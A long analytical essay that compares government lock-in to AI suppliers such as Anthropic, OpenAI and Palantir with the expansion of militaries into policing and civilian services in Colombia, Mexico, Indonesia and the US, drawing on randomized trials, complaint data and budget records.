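AI providers now offer similar help. Anthropic is starting a programme to help agencies put Claude to use, and xAI's offer includes engineers who assist with integration. An agency may need this help to get any value from the product, but it would have to rebuild each connection the engineers build if it switched to another supplier.

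ProPublica has compared the dollar deals with Microsoft's earlier offer and warned agencies to be wary of "freebies". The comparison is weaker because Microsoft was upgrading software that agencies already relied on, whereas ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini arrived at about the same time as separate products, and an agency could try all three. Microsoft's OneGov deal resembles the earlier offer more closely because, besides the free year of Copilot, it gives agencies 70 per cent off the cost of moving from G3 to G5.

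Large suppliers' discounts can also hurt smaller competitors. Bell reports in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* that Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform, formally protested the dollar deals in August 2025. In the formula, the rival's price *r* limits what the current supplier can charge. If cheap offers drive rivals out of the government market, that limit rises even for an agency whose switching cost is low.

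### Britain's move to the cloud

In 2011, the British government set out to reduce its reliance on a few large IT contractors. It adopted a presumption against IT contracts worth more than £100 million, broke up large contracts as they expired and encouraged departments to use cloud services. By one measure this worked. In 2023/24, small and medium-sized firms won £1.32 billion, or 44 per cent, of spending through G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services.

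But the public sector now spends more than £1 billion a year on cloud services, much of it with a few very large companies. In *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025), Chad Bond of the IT firm Zaizi says the government has traded "one form of lock-in for another". Departments also had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves and did not hire enough engineers and commercial staff to do it well.

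Bond's firm competes for government work and would benefit from the changes he wants. High spending is also weak evidence of lock-in, since departments may like the service. Still, Horton reports that departments find it increasingly hard to move their systems between cloud companies. Using more suppliers can work well where a department has the skills to manage them. Britain's National Crime Agency replaced large consulting firms with smaller specialists and cut its development cycles from 8–16 months to 2–3 weeks.

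US agencies could end up in the same position with AI. They can reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where switching to another model may take little work. But leaving the cloud company would mean moving their data and the programs that use it. As with Palantir's Maven, an agency can have many models to choose from but very little choice about the system that connects them. Some OneGov cloud deals reduce this problem by cutting the fees for moving data out. Microsoft waives these fees and Google halves them, but agencies would still have to pay to rebuild the programs.

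### Do falling prices make lock-in harmless?

AI prices are falling so quickly that suppliers may seem to have little chance of exploiting their customers. The research group Epoch AI has found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls steeply, though the rate differs greatly between tasks. Several companies also sell models of similar ability, so a supplier that kept its old prices would soon be charging far more than its competitors.

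Falling prices limit how much an agency can lose, but they don't remove the premium. If the rival's price in the example fell by 90 per cent, from $191 to about $19 per user, the current supplier could still charge about $119. The agency would still be overpaying by $100 per user a year, and its price would be about six times the rival's. It might not mind, because its bill would have fallen by more than half. The premium shrinks only if switching also gets cheaper. AI may help with that, because coding tools can rebuild data connections and rival models can often follow the same written instructions.

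Rapid progress can also reduce the number of years in the formula. An agency that expects to keep a new model for four years can spread the cost of switching over that period. If it expects another supplier to release a better model within a year, it has only one year to recover the cost, and the highest premium in the example rises from $100 to $400 per user. Close rivals make it possible to leave, but each switch is less worthwhile if the lead keeps changing, so officials may reasonably decide to stay and wait for their own supplier to catch up.

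Total spending may not fall either. Epoch AI measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, but agencies tend to want newer models and to use them for more work. If a department's staff replace short questions with automated tasks that use thousands of times as many tokens, its bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

For ordinary office work, the evidence still suggests that lock-in to a particular AI provider is weak. Many agencies cut off Claude within days of Trump's order, the Food and Drug Administration moved to a competitor, and OpenAI and Anthropic renewed at a discount. The health department's purchase is a warning, but the department could replace a chatbot used for drafting and summarising.

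Price matters much less where a model does something the agency's own staff cannot. Anthropic says a federal security team used its Mythos model to find and fix a flaw in a critical system in about two days, after human testers had missed it a month earlier. If the team is expected to keep working at that speed, it will need a model at least as good, whatever the price. It will then depend on Anthropic unless a rival's model can find the same flaws, which the team can learn only by testing one before it needs to switch.

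## Soldiers as police: the Cali experiment and the Mexican record

Long before governments bought AI models, they asked their armed forces to do work that civilian agencies did badly, so researchers have had more time to measure the results. Military policing, also called constabularization, is the use of soldiers for ordinary law enforcement, such as patrols, searches and checkpoints. In *The Militarization of Law Enforcement* (2019), Flores-Macías and Zarkin counted nine Latin American countries where soldiers did this work continually and nationwide, and four more where they did it in particular areas for limited periods.

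### Why governments send soldiers

Police in much of Latin America are badly paid, trained and equipped, and some work with the gangs they are supposed to arrest, so criminals have little reason to fear the police. Soldiers have better training, transport and communications, and often face stricter rules on using force. A president can deploy them within days, whereas rebuilding a police force takes years and usually needs the legislature's help.

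In a 2012 survey of 19 Latin American countries, cited in *Mano dura* (Spanish for "iron fist") by Blair, Mendoza-Mora and Weintraub (2025), 78 per cent of people agreed that soldiers should help fight crime. Opponents argue that armies train soldiers to defeat enemies, not to calm disputes or investigate crimes, and that gangs may respond with more violence.

It is hard to tell from crime figures alone who is right, because governments usually send soldiers where crime is already bad. If murders then increase, the soldiers may have caused the increase or arrived when murders were already rising.

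### The trial in Cali

Blair and Weintraub (2023), in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which city blocks soldiers would patrol. They worked in Cali, Colombia's third-largest city, where the 2018 homicide rate was 46.7 per 100,000 residents, more than three times Bogotá's. The city had already decided to send soldiers to two violent districts with about 215,000 residents. The researchers assigned 214 blocks to receive patrols. Another 765 blocks bordered at least one of them, and the remaining 275 were the control group.

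The patrols ran from 30 September to 18 November 2019, on weekdays between 5 p.m. and midnight. Teams of six to eight heavily armed soldiers checked identity papers, searched people for drugs and weapons, set up roadblocks and detained suspects. They visited each assigned block about every six days for an average of 11 minutes, or roughly an hour and a half per block over the seven weeks.

The researchers used official records of murders, robberies, thefts, drug sales and illegal weapons, along with complaints of abuse filed with the attorney general. They also surveyed more than 10,000 residents and business owners in two rounds. The table compares patrolled and adjacent blocks with the control group.

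| Outcome | Blocks | Period | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | p-value from reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes per block | Patrolled | During | 0.003 more | 0.068 fewer to 0.074 more | 0.96 |
| Recorded crimes per block | Adjacent | During | 0.038 fewer | 0.097 fewer to 0.022 more | 0.41 |
| Recorded crimes per block | Patrolled | After | 0.110 more | 0.011 to 0.208 more | 0.14 |
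| Recorded crimes per block | Adjacent | After | 0.083 more | 0.003 fewer to 0.169 more | 0.14 |
| People reporting abuse by police | Patrolled | During | 3.7 points more | 1.6 to 5.8 points more | 0.10 |
| People reporting abuse by soldiers | Patrolled | During | 1.0 point more | 0.1 points fewer to 2.2 more | 0.43 |
| People reporting abuse by police | Adjacent | After | 3.0 points more | 0.7 to 5.3 points more | 0.03 |

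The last column comes from a test in which a computer repeatedly reassigns the blocks at random and counts how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears. This test is usually stricter than the standard one, and it suits this trial because a block's chance of being in the control group depended on where its neighbours were.

The patrols did not noticeably reduce crime while they were running, even at night, when the soldiers were out. But the estimate is less precise than Blair and Weintraub suggest when they say the study could detect small changes. Control blocks averaged 0.160 crimes each, which is equivalent to about 34 crimes across 214 blocks. The confidence interval runs from about 15 fewer crimes to 16 more. A very large fall in crime is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a fall of two-fifths.

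In the six weeks after the patrols ended, the patrolled blocks had about 24 more crimes than expected, an increase of 69 per cent. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Military Policing Program in Colombia*, a summary by the research organisation that helped run the trial, calls this increase statistically significant. It is on the standard test, but on the stricter one an increase that large would appear about one time in seven even if the patrols had no effect. Residents were also no more likely to say that someone in their household had been a victim. So the evidence that the patrols increased crime is fairly weak.

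People on the patrolled and adjacent blocks reported seeing more crime afterwards. They may have become more watchful, which could also have put more crimes into the official records. Blair and Weintraub doubt this explanation because the types of crime don't match. Residents reported seeing more drug dealing and illegal weapons, for example, while the records showed more thefts and armed robberies.

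Surprisingly, the police seem to have behaved worse than the soldiers. About 5 per cent of people on patrolled blocks reported seeing or hearing about police abuse, compared with about 1.5 per cent on control blocks. Only 10 of the 2,085 people in that survey reported abuse by soldiers. Colombian soldiers can detain suspects, but only the police can arrest them, so the patrols may have given the police more opportunities to mistreat people.

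Other sources did not confirm the increase. The attorney general received one complaint from the two districts during the patrols, about a traffic officer. Civilian monitors who accompanied the soldiers recorded one minor case of verbal abuse. But the soldiers knew the monitors were there and might have acted differently without them.

### Residents wanted more soldiers

The patrols seem to have made the army more popular even though they did not reduce crime. To measure demand for more patrols, Blair, Mendoza-Mora and Weintraub set up an anonymous hotline. Two to three months after the patrols ended, interviewers gave each person they surveyed a flyer with a number to call or text to ask for more soldiers in the neighbourhood. Each flyer had a code for the block, so the researchers could count requests by block. People knew that the government might not respond.

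This is a better test of demand than a survey question because people had to act on their own after the interview. Control blocks produced an average of 0.028 requests each and patrolled blocks 0.081, nearly three times as many. The increase of 0.053 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.098, calculated from the paper's standard error. But these rates amount to only about eight requests from the control blocks and 17 from the patrolled ones. At most, little more than 1 per cent of the people interviewed on patrolled blocks used the hotline, so the result reflects the behaviour of a keen minority.

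A second experiment reached many more people. Interviewers showed respondents pairs of pictures, each of a soldier or a police officer with a rifle or a pistol. The pictures were otherwise identical. Respondents said which person would make them feel safer, and which was more likely to deter crime, commit abuses or be corrupt. They strongly preferred the soldier regardless of the weapon, somewhat more so on patrolled blocks (p = 0.049).

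The most worrying finding is that people on patrolled and adjacent blocks were more likely to say a military coup would be justified when there is a lot of crime. About 47 per cent of people on control blocks said so, and the share was 4.8 percentage points higher in both other groups, with confidence intervals of about 1 to 9 points for patrolled blocks and 1.5 to 8 points for adjacent ones. People on patrolled blocks were also more willing to bypass the law to deal with a crime immediately. They were no more willing to see civilians beat up a thief, or to support a coup in response to corruption.

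Blair and colleagues did not include the prediction about coups in the plan they registered before the trial, so the result calls for some caution. Telling an interviewer that a coup might be justified is also very different from supporting one. Still, a change of nearly five points is large for patrols that spent about 90 minutes on each block.

Residents wanted more military patrols even though the patrols did not work. Most probably could not tell, since they could see soldiers on the corner but not the crime rate on comparable blocks. Fear of the police may matter too. Of the 49 local civil society leaders the researchers interviewed, all but two supported military patrols. One said, "I live in fear of the police." If the patrols gave the police more chances to abuse people, and residents blamed only the police, the patrols may have increased demand for soldiers by worsening the problem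 soldiers were supposed to solve. Blair and colleagues suggest this explanation, but the trial did not test it directly.

Elections did little to hold anyone to account for the policy. Cali elected a mayor during the patrols, and people on patrolled blocks were no more likely to vote for right-wing candidates, who in Latin America usually favour military policing. Many of the leaders interviewed did not know where the candidates stood. In 30 other Colombian cities, only 32 of 220 mayoral candidates took a clear position on military policing, and 24 of those, from both left and right, were in favour.

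### What the trial cannot show

Seven weeks is typical for such operations in Latin America, but too short to show what happens when soldiers stay for years. Criminals might learn to avoid or bribe them. Soldiers who patrol every day might start to behave more like the police and lose the public's trust.

The trial also compared blocks that had soldiers and police with blocks that had only police, so it can't show whether sending more police officers would have worked better than sending soldiers, which is the choice many mayors face. Because the control blocks were in the same neighbourhoods, the trial would not have detected a deterrent effect that reduced crime across the whole district.

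Cali's gangs fight over small territories, so the results might be different where one cartel controls a whole region and can fight an army. An experiment with city blocks also could not detect changes in national institutions, such as a legislature that stops funding police reform because soldiers are already on the streets.

### The National Guard in Washington

More favourable evidence comes from Washington, D.C., where President Trump deployed the National Guard, a US military reserve force, on 11 August 2025. In *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?*, Gonzalez (2026) compared how crime changed after that date in areas with and without troops, then compared that difference with the same weeks in earlier years to remove seasonal changes, such as a yearly fall in thefts when tourists leave. Gonzalez found that robberies, vehicle thefts and other thefts fell and assaults with dangerous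 weapons rose, but detected no effect on homicides or burglaries.

A study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, was also partly favourable. In *Better Policing, Not National Guard, Responsible for D.C.'s Recent Crime Decline*, Cutlip (2026) reports that thefts, vehicle break-ins and similar crimes fell by 24 per cent but that the deployment had no measurable effect on violent crime. American police normally count robbery as violent crime, so the two studies partly disagree.

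The Guard stood mainly in busy public places, where a uniform is likely to deter thieves. Most of the violence was in poorer neighbourhoods, where the city's police had been making progress before the Guard arrived, according to WTOP (2026). The Guard's placement may also explain why the results differ from Cali's, since soldiers who stay in a busy area for months are much harder for a thief to ignore than soldiers who pass through for 11 minutes every six days. The federal task force in Washington also included hundreds of law enforcement officers, who may deserve some of the credit.

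Reason's *D.C.'s Crime Drop Didn't Require a Military Deployment* (2026) cites the Niskanen study's estimate that the deployment cost over $300 million and returned less than a dollar for every dollar spent. The force still grew from 800 troops to 2,673 in ten months. In June 2026, NPR's *National Guard has done little to reduce violent crime in D.C* (2026) reported plans for 5,000 troops that summer.

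Hall (2026), in *Trump Administration’s $1.7 Billion National Guard Deployments Fail To Reduce Urban Crime*, looks at the deployments in several US cities together and finds no reduction in violent crime. Hall wrote for the Center for American Progress, a centre-left advocacy group, so this finding deserves less weight than the work on Washington.

Supporters of military policing can also cite Bove and Gavrilova (2017) and Harris and colleagues (2017), who found benefits from giving military equipment to American police. Later research has mostly contradicted these findings, and they concern police using military equipment rather than soldiers doing police work.

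### Ten years of complaints in Mexico

Mexico offers much better evidence about long deployments. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón put the armed forces in charge of fighting organised crime, and soldiers have policed large parts of the country ever since. *The Consequences of Militarized Policing for Human Rights* (Flores-Macías and Zarkin, 2024) studied complaints to the National Human Rights Commission between 2000 and 2016. More than 12,000 of them accused federal forces of serious abuses such as torture, arbitrary detention or killing. The government refused to release its deployment records until the researchers won a series of appeals.

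The researchers compared municipalities where soldiers policed in a given year with others that had no soldiers that year but had the same deployment history over the previous three years. Among the municipalities without soldiers, they gave more weight to those with similar homicide rates, cartel conflicts, levels of development and earlier complaints. They then measured how complaints changed in each group.

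Serious complaints rose by 0.42 per 100,000 residents in the first year of a deployment, and by 0.43 to 0.61 in each of the next three years. The average without soldiers was 0.28, so these are increases of 150 to 218 per cent. With the first-year increase, a city of 100,000 people would go from about one serious complaint every three and a half years to one every 17 months.

Two further tests support the result. Complaints did not increase when soldiers came to help after natural disasters, so the mere sight of soldiers does not explain the change. Complaints against the social security institute also did not increase where soldiers were policing, which suggests that people there had not simply become more willing to complain about the government.

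A complaint is not proof of abuse, though, and some victims never make one. Human rights lawyers told the researchers that people are often afraid to accuse soldiers, so the true increase may be larger. Officials may also have sent soldiers to places where they expected violence to get worse, and matching on past violence can't fully correct for that.

Complaint counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the commission handles only complaints against federal bodies. If soldiers replaced abusive municipal police, federal complaints could rise even while residents suffered less abuse overall.

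Other evidence makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. In nine states where soldiers and federal police worked on the same operations, soldiers drew 35.7 serious complaints a year per 1,000 personnel, compared with 19 for the police. In a survey of Mexican prisoners, 74 per cent of those detained by soldiers reported physical violence, almost 15 percentage points more than among those detained by civilian forces. Soldiers may have arrested more dangerous people, but the gap does not support the idea that military discipline protects suspects. Complaints against the federal police also rose during the joint operations, which fits the pattern of police abuse in Cali.

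The armed forces may have improved with time. Where soldiers stayed continuously, the effect on complaints shrank after about six years, which Flores-Macías and Zarkin credit to pressure from human rights groups and better training. But Mexico News Daily, citing a Human Rights Watch review, reports that complaints against the army and the new National Guard have increased since 2018, reaching 940 in 2021, the most in eight years.

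Victims have often struggled to get a hearing, in part because the law did not clearly cover soldiers doing police work. In 2011 soldiers in Monterrey shot Jorge Otilio, a 29-year-old on his way to work, and planted a weapon on him, unaware that security cameras were recording. A civilian judge sent the case to a military tribunal, which said it had no jurisdiction because the soldiers had been acting as police. The case went back and forth for years. This was an accountability gap, since no court would take responsibility for judging the soldiers even though video showed who had fired.

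### Police reform that stalls

Governments often say that using soldiers will give them time to reform the police. In the regional survey by Flores-Macías and Zarkin, countries with little or no military policing had generally carried out police reforms. Of the nine countries where soldiers policed nationwide, only Colombia, Honduras and Venezuela had done so, while the other six had struggled with reform or had not tried it.

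The researchers argue that deploying soldiers makes police reform less urgent. Patrols are visible and popular, while training detectives is slow and wins few votes, and a president who withdraws the troops risks looking soft on crime. Funding also tends to go to the military. Between 2005 and 2019, Mexico increased its military budget by three times as much as its federal police budget. It repeatedly postponed deadlines for certifying police officers. A planned new police force of at least 40,000 ended up with 5,000 members, and the soldiers it was supposed to relieve stayed on the streets.

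This comparison can't prove that military policing prevents reform, because the countries whose police are hardest to reform are also the most likely to call in the army. The three exceptions show that a government can use soldiers as police and still reform its police. The comparison also can't prove that deployment increases violence. Homicides rose after deployment in six of the nine countries, at least for a time, but fell in Ecuador and stayed on trend in Venezuela.

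The Mexican details make the argument more convincing than the regional count does. In *Militarized Transformation*, a report for the human rights group WOLA, Brewer writes that successive presidents called the deployment temporary while it became permanent in practice. In 2019 the government began replacing the federal police with the National Guard, a force made up largely of soldiers, and in 2022 it formally moved police functions to the defence ministry. A president who now wanted to withdraw the soldiers would first have to build a civilian federal police force to replace them.

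## Armed forces running civilian services: Mexico and Indonesia

Besides policing, Mexico's soldiers and marines now run customs offices, seaports, airports, a railway, hotels and an airline. They took on this work without a coup. Álvarez, a researcher at the campaign group México Unido Contra la Delincuencia (MUCD), and a co-author stress that civilian governments of different ideologies handed it over voluntarily. Indonesia's army had an even larger civilian role until 1998, when it began to give up most of it. A 2025 law restored some of that role.

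### How the inventory counts transfers

MUCD and two research groups, Intersecta and the Drug Policy Program, compiled a National Inventory of Militarization, which lists legal acts that gave the armed forces a civilian function, a civilian budget or both. Schools for Chiapas' *AMLO's Government Has Militarized Mexico Most, Mexico United against Crime Inventory Shows* reports at least 291 such acts between 2006 and 2023, made up of two constitutional reforms, 12 reforms of federal law, 19 presidential decrees and 258 agreements between the armed forces and a federal, state or municipal body. Legislators therefore approved fewer than one in 20 of these acts.

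The total is a rough measure because each act counts once, regardless of size. A law that transfers control of the country's ports counts the same as a ministry's agreement to pay for a barracks. In 28 of the agreements, civilian money went to military work but no civilian function was transferred. The inventory also omits agreements that the researchers could not obtain, and its count of agreements stops in 2022.

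The trend in federal agreements is more informative than the total. The table shows figures from Mexico Daily Post's *AMLO’s Government, the One That Has Militarized Mexico the Most* (2024) and yearly averages calculated from them.

| President | Federal agreements | Average per year | Share for civilian work unrelated to public security | Such agreements per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felipe Calderón (2006–2012) | 21 | 3.5 | 43% | 1.5 |
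| Enrique Peña Nieto (2012–2018) | 55 | 9.2 | 69% | 6.3 |
| Andrés Manuel López Obrador (first four years) | 51 | 12.8 | 83% | 10.6 |

The militarisation of the Mexican state increased most, proportionally, under Peña Nieto, although López Obrador gets most of the blame for it. Calderón's agreements mostly concerned security, while later ones covered the environment, health, social policy and public works.

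Officials can sign an agreement without a vote or a public debate. Many agreements omit the sum involved or leave it unclear when they expire. Of the 250 that transferred civilian money, the researchers could establish the amount for only half. Presidents also had broad legal authority to assign civilian services to the armed forces. RESDAL's *Atlas Comparativo de la Defensa en América Latina y Caribe* (2024), a reference work on the region's armed forces, lists among the defence ministry's duties any civilian services that the president assigns to the army and air force.

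The biggest later changes came through legislation. In September 2024, Congress amended the constitution to put the National Guard, the main federal police force, under the defence ministry. In July 2025, it passed a new National Guard law and amended eight others. The inventory's method would count the 2024 amendment as a third constitutional reform, but it could count the 2025 legislation as one act or nine, so an updated total would be a poor measure of how much power had moved.

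### Customs, ports, airports and a railway

President López Obrador saw military management as a way to fight corruption, according to the human rights group WOLA. Customs was an obvious place to try it, because officials there can earn a large bribe by waving through one container. On 1 January 2022 a new agency took over customs from the tax service, which belongs to the finance ministry, and that June he appointed a retired general to run it. Opportimes' *Armed forces at Mexican customs* (2025) reports that 5,431 soldiers and marines were working in customs by mid-2025. The army coordinated 32 offices at land borders and inland, and the navy coordinated 18, nearly all at seaports.

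A change in the law gave the navy the ports. For the airports and the railway, the president mainly used decrees that created state companies under military control. The armed forces now operate 12 airports, according to an MUCD report summarised in Aristegui Noticias' *El negocio de la militarización* (2026).

The railway is the Maya Train, a tourist line around the Yucatán peninsula that the army helped to build and now owns. Unusually, López Obrador created lock-in on purpose by giving the railway to the army. He wanted to guarantee that nobody could privatise it later, "no matter who is in the government". A government may have good reason to protect a public asset from a hasty sale, but this method also makes it harder for a future government to give the railway to a civilian public operator.

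The army did offer speed. It took part in 2,823 construction projects between 2019 and 2023, compared with 851 in the previous 13 years, according to defence minister's figures that El Reportero de la Comunidad cites from IMCO, a Mexican think tank. A president limited to one six-year term has a strong reason to use builders who follow orders and can't strike. But IMCO also found irregular spending and a lack of information about subcontractors, so the number of projects is a poor guide to their cost or quality.

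### Money outside the normal budget

In 2024 more than half of the budget of Mexico's defence ministry went to companies it ran, 142.7 billion pesos out of 259.4 billion, according to RESDAL. The Maya Train alone received 125.9 billion pesos (about $7.5 billion), nearly half of the ministry's budget.

This spending has since fallen, but military budgets remain well above their level before López Obrador took office, according to El Economista's *Alertan falta de transparencia en recursos de milicia* (2026), which also reports on MUCD's research. The armed forces held another 87.7 billion pesos in nine public trusts at the end of 2025. The largest of these, which pays for military equipment, was the third largest of its type in the federal government. A trust can keep money from one year to the next, so a ministry with a large balance has less need to ask Congress for more.

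The federal audit office, ASF, can see some of this. It compared the equipment trust's reported balance for 2024 with the trust's bank statements and found that they matched. This is good evidence that the money was there, but it doesn't show whether the army needed to keep 57 billion pesos in a trust.

Outsiders have a harder time getting information about services the military runs. López Obrador's government treated customs and the Maya Train as matters of national security, which allowed officials to withhold information that a civilian operator would normally publish, as UNAM's *Fuerzas Armadas en aduanas, trampa para la transparencia* explains. In May 2023 the Supreme Court struck down a decree that gave the president's priority projects this status. López Obrador issued a new one for the railway and several other projects the same day. In March 2025 his successor's government closed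 the independent institute that ruled on refused information requests and gave its work to a ministry that answers to the president.

The companies are financially weak and rely on federal transfers, according to MUCD. This gives the government some leverage, since it could force changes by cutting the subsidy. But the military company has also received thousands of hectares of land. MUCD estimates that between 2023 and 2026 the state issued at least 294 decrees related to the Maya Train that expropriated land or declared it necessary for public use. A president who wanted a civilian railway would have to take back the land as well as replace the managers.

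### The navy fuel-smuggling case

A criminal case against naval officers is the best test so far of the anti-corruption argument. Smugglers avoid Mexico's fuel taxes by declaring petrol or diesel as another product, and they need help from customs officials to do it on a large scale. Prosecutors say a network called Los Primos ("the cousins") brought fuel in through seaports, where the navy runs customs.

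Hernández (2026) reports in *FGR pide 60 años de prisión para vicealmirante Farías Laguna* that prosecutors asked in December 2026 for a 60-year sentence for Vice Admiral Manuel Roberto Farías Laguna. They accuse him of being one of the network's leaders and want 30 to 60 years for each of the 11 marines and former officials charged. In August, a judge had allowed a separate case against his brother, a rear admiral, to go forward (El Imparcial, *Vinculan a proceso al contralmirante Fernando Farías Laguna por huachicol fiscal*, 2026). No court has convicted either man.

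Prosecutors say the brothers arranged jobs and promotions in both customs and the navy, according to El Imparcial's *FGR detalló que los hermanos Farías operaban red de huachicol fiscal* (2026). If that is true, military hierarchy made the smuggling easier, because it let officers post accomplices to the right docks. The alleged activity dates from at least 2023, soon after the armed forces took charge of customs.

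Even before a verdict, the case undermines the idea that military control can replace outside checks. It also shows that civilian prosecutors can charge senior officers in a civilian court. It doesn't show that the navy is more corrupt than the civilians it replaced. Smuggling is hidden, so nobody can compare the two reliably, and a similar network among civilians might never have reached court.

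In 2020 US agents arrested Salvador Cienfuegos, a general and former Mexican defence minister, on drug charges. After Mexico's government protested, US prosecutors dropped the case and sent him home, and Mexican prosecutors soon closed their own investigation. WOLA argues that the president put the army's interests ahead of criminal justice. Anger at a secret US investigation of a Mexican minister could also explain the protest, but not why Mexican prosecutors closed the case without, in WOLA's view, properly examining references to collusion in the central messages.

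The scandal seems to have done little harm to the navy's public reputation. In December 2025, three months after the vice admiral's arrest, 83 per cent of Mexican adults called the navy effective at public security, compared with 51.8 per cent for state police, according to the statistics agency INEGI (2026). Politicians therefore still have little to gain by taking work away from the navy.

### How the National Guard became a military force

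When Congress created Mexico's National Guard in 2019, the constitution described it as a civilian institution, and it belonged to the civilian security ministry. But most of its members were soldiers or marines, and its commander was a general. The defence ministry took operational control in October 2020, according to official documents that WOLA describes. In 2022 Congress passed a law to transfer administrative control as well.

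The Supreme Court struck down the main part of that law in April 2023 because the constitution required a civilian force. Then the governing coalition won a large majority in the 2024 election and changed the constitution. The Guard is now part of the permanent armed forces, alongside the army, navy and air force, as Centro Prodh's *Modelos de seguridad* (2025) notes. The law that followed, published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se expide la Ley de la Guardia Nacional* (2025), also amended the codes of military justice and criminal procedure.

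In *How Mexico Locked In Its Militarized Police State*, Ivey (2026) argues that future governments will have very few opportunities to build an alternative. A new majority could amend the constitution again, but it would still have to rebuild a civilian federal police force. El Cronista, citing research by the think tank México Evalúa, reports that Mexico's military security bodies, including the Guard, had more than three times the budget of the civilian ones in 2023. Ivey leaves open the less drastic remedy of training the Guard to behave more like police while it stays under the defence ministry.

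### Indonesia's withdrawal and return

Indonesia shows that an army can give up civilian power on a large scale. Under Suharto, a general who ruled from the mid-1960s until 1998, a doctrine called *dwifungsi* ("dual function") gave the armed forces a role in politics as well as defence. Serving officers became ministers, provincial governors and district heads. The armed forces, which included the national police, had reserved seats in parliament and ran businesses that paid for some of their activities outside the state budget.

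Suharto resigned in May 1998 after a financial crisis and mass protests. Over the next six years, the armed forces lost their seats in parliament, the police became a separate institution, and officers in civilian jobs had to either give up those jobs or leave the military. A 2004 law barred serving soldiers from civilian posts except in ten institutions, most of them concerned with security. It also required the government to take over the military's businesses within five years.

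The army could not easily resist withdrawing, because the public blamed it for killing and kidnapping opponents of the old regime. Some senior officers also wanted to leave politics. But the withdrawal probably lasted because civilians were ready to take over. Political parties wanted the governorships for their own candidates, a large civil service already did most of the administration, and the police had their own ranks and commanders before they became independent.

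After the reforms, the army kept its territorial command, a network of posts that runs parallel to civilian government down to the villages. It also kept some money of its own, because the takeover of military businesses was incomplete and many foundations and cooperatives stayed within the armed forces' reach. Parliament never made the changes needed to try soldiers in civilian courts for ordinary crimes.

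Later governments found this network useful. Joko Widodo, a civilian who became president in 2014, wanted Indonesia to grow more rice, and soldiers were already stationed near the farms. His ministries signed agreements for the army to help with agriculture and other civilian programmes, much as Mexican ministries did. Each agreement could solve a real problem, since a district short of agricultural advisers might well have a sergeant with a motorcycle who could visit farms.

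His successor, Prabowo Subianto, is a former general who was once married to Suharto's daughter. In March 2025, five months after he took office, parliament amended the 2004 law with the support of every party. Serving officers can now hold posts in 14 institutions, up from ten, including the attorney general's office and the agencies for disasters and counter-terrorism. The amendment also raised retirement ages, which keeps more senior officers in service and looking for posts.

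The law restores neither the reserved seats nor military governors, and officers must still leave the service before taking a civilian post that is not on its list. Students and rights groups therefore overstated its effect when they protested that *dwifungsi* was coming back. The government could argue that a published list is better than informal appointments. However, officers had already held some posts outside the old list, and parliament responded by lengthening it. Officials who want to appoint officers to posts outside the new list have reason to expect parliament to lengthen it again.

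### The Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers has done civilian work for two centuries without taking over the civilian agencies around it. It dredges harbours, maintains river locks and builds flood defences. In 1824 Congress gave it money to clear rivers, and in 1936 Congress made flood control a national task. This civil works programme is separate from the Corps' construction for the military.

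A town that wants the Corps to build a flood wall first needs Congress to authorise a study, in which the Corps compares the wall's expected benefits with its cost. If the result is favourable, Congress may authorise construction, usually in a water law that it passes about every two years. It then votes on the money separately each year. The state or local government normally pays part of the cost, typically 35 per cent for flood protection, so it has a reason to question an extravagant design. Almost all of the Corps' staff are civilians, private companies do most of the building, and a civilian assistant secretary oversees the programme.

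This procedure is slow, and many authorised projects wait years for funds. It also hasn't stopped the Corps from wanting more work. In 2000 the Army's inspector general found that Corps officials had manipulated a study to justify larger locks on the upper Mississippi, after one of their own economists reported them. Members of Congress who want projects in their districts may not look closely for such faults.

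A clearly defined role also does not guarantee that victims of mistakes will be compensated. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, floodwalls designed by the Corps collapsed, and the Corps later admitted design faults. A federal judge still dismissed residents' claims over the floodwalls in 2008 because a 1928 law protects the government from liability for flood damage.

The Corps has also worked around Congress on a president's orders. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency and moved $3.6 billion from military construction to a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full, and the Corps managed much of the building. That money came from outside the civil works programme. Congress votes separately on each civil works project, which would have made such a transfer harder.

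### What kept a military role limited

| Condition | Mexico: customs and the Maya Train | Indonesia after 2004 | US Army Corps: civil works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature approves each task | Rarely; mostly decrees and rules | It set a list of posts, but ministries added tasks by agreement | Yes, for most projects |
| Legislature controls the money | Partly; trusts and company income weaken control | Partly; military foundations survived | Yes, year by year |
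| Civilians can do the work | Yes, but the military now holds the posts and assets | Yes, in most of government | Yes; civilians already do nearly all of it |
| Outsiders can examine the work | National security rules restrict access | Weakly; military courts try soldiers | Mostly; studies and budgets are public |

A legal list of permitted military tasks helps, but a large legislative majority can change it, as happened with Mexico's constitution and Indonesia's 2004 law. Control over money is harder to evade because it requires a new decision every year. The US Army Corps of Engineers has to ask Congress for funding at each stage of a flood wall, whereas a Mexican military trust can keep unspent money for later years.

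A capable civilian institution may matter most. Indonesia's police have stayed separate from the army for a quarter of a century, through the same political changes that weakened the ban on soldiers holding civilian posts. They have their own budget, careers and political allies, and would fight any attempt to return them to military command. Mexico abolished its federal police, so when Congress put the National Guard under the army in 2024, no civilian force of comparable size was left to object or offer to do the job.

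## What carries over from armies to AI providers, and what does not

Mexico's army and the software company Palantir took on work that governments had struggled to do in other ways, and both are now hard to remove. But a company has customers rather than soldiers, so evidence about armies and evidence about companies may each be a poor guide to the other. The table compares the cases on the same four questions, with technology suppliers listed before armed forces.

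| Case | How the role grew | Who could stop it | Who answered for errors | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Officials approved each contract | The Pentagon; Anthropic could not switch off installed copies | Untested; only the Pentagon and its contractors could investigate | Unknown; courts interrupted a 180-day removal |
| Maven | Commanders' demand, then officials' memos | The Pentagon or Congress | An officer orders each strike; error rates are not public | Several years' work, by the Army's 2023 estimate |
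| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic and US officials chose the users | The Commerce Department, within hours | The government never published its order | Small; the model was three days old |
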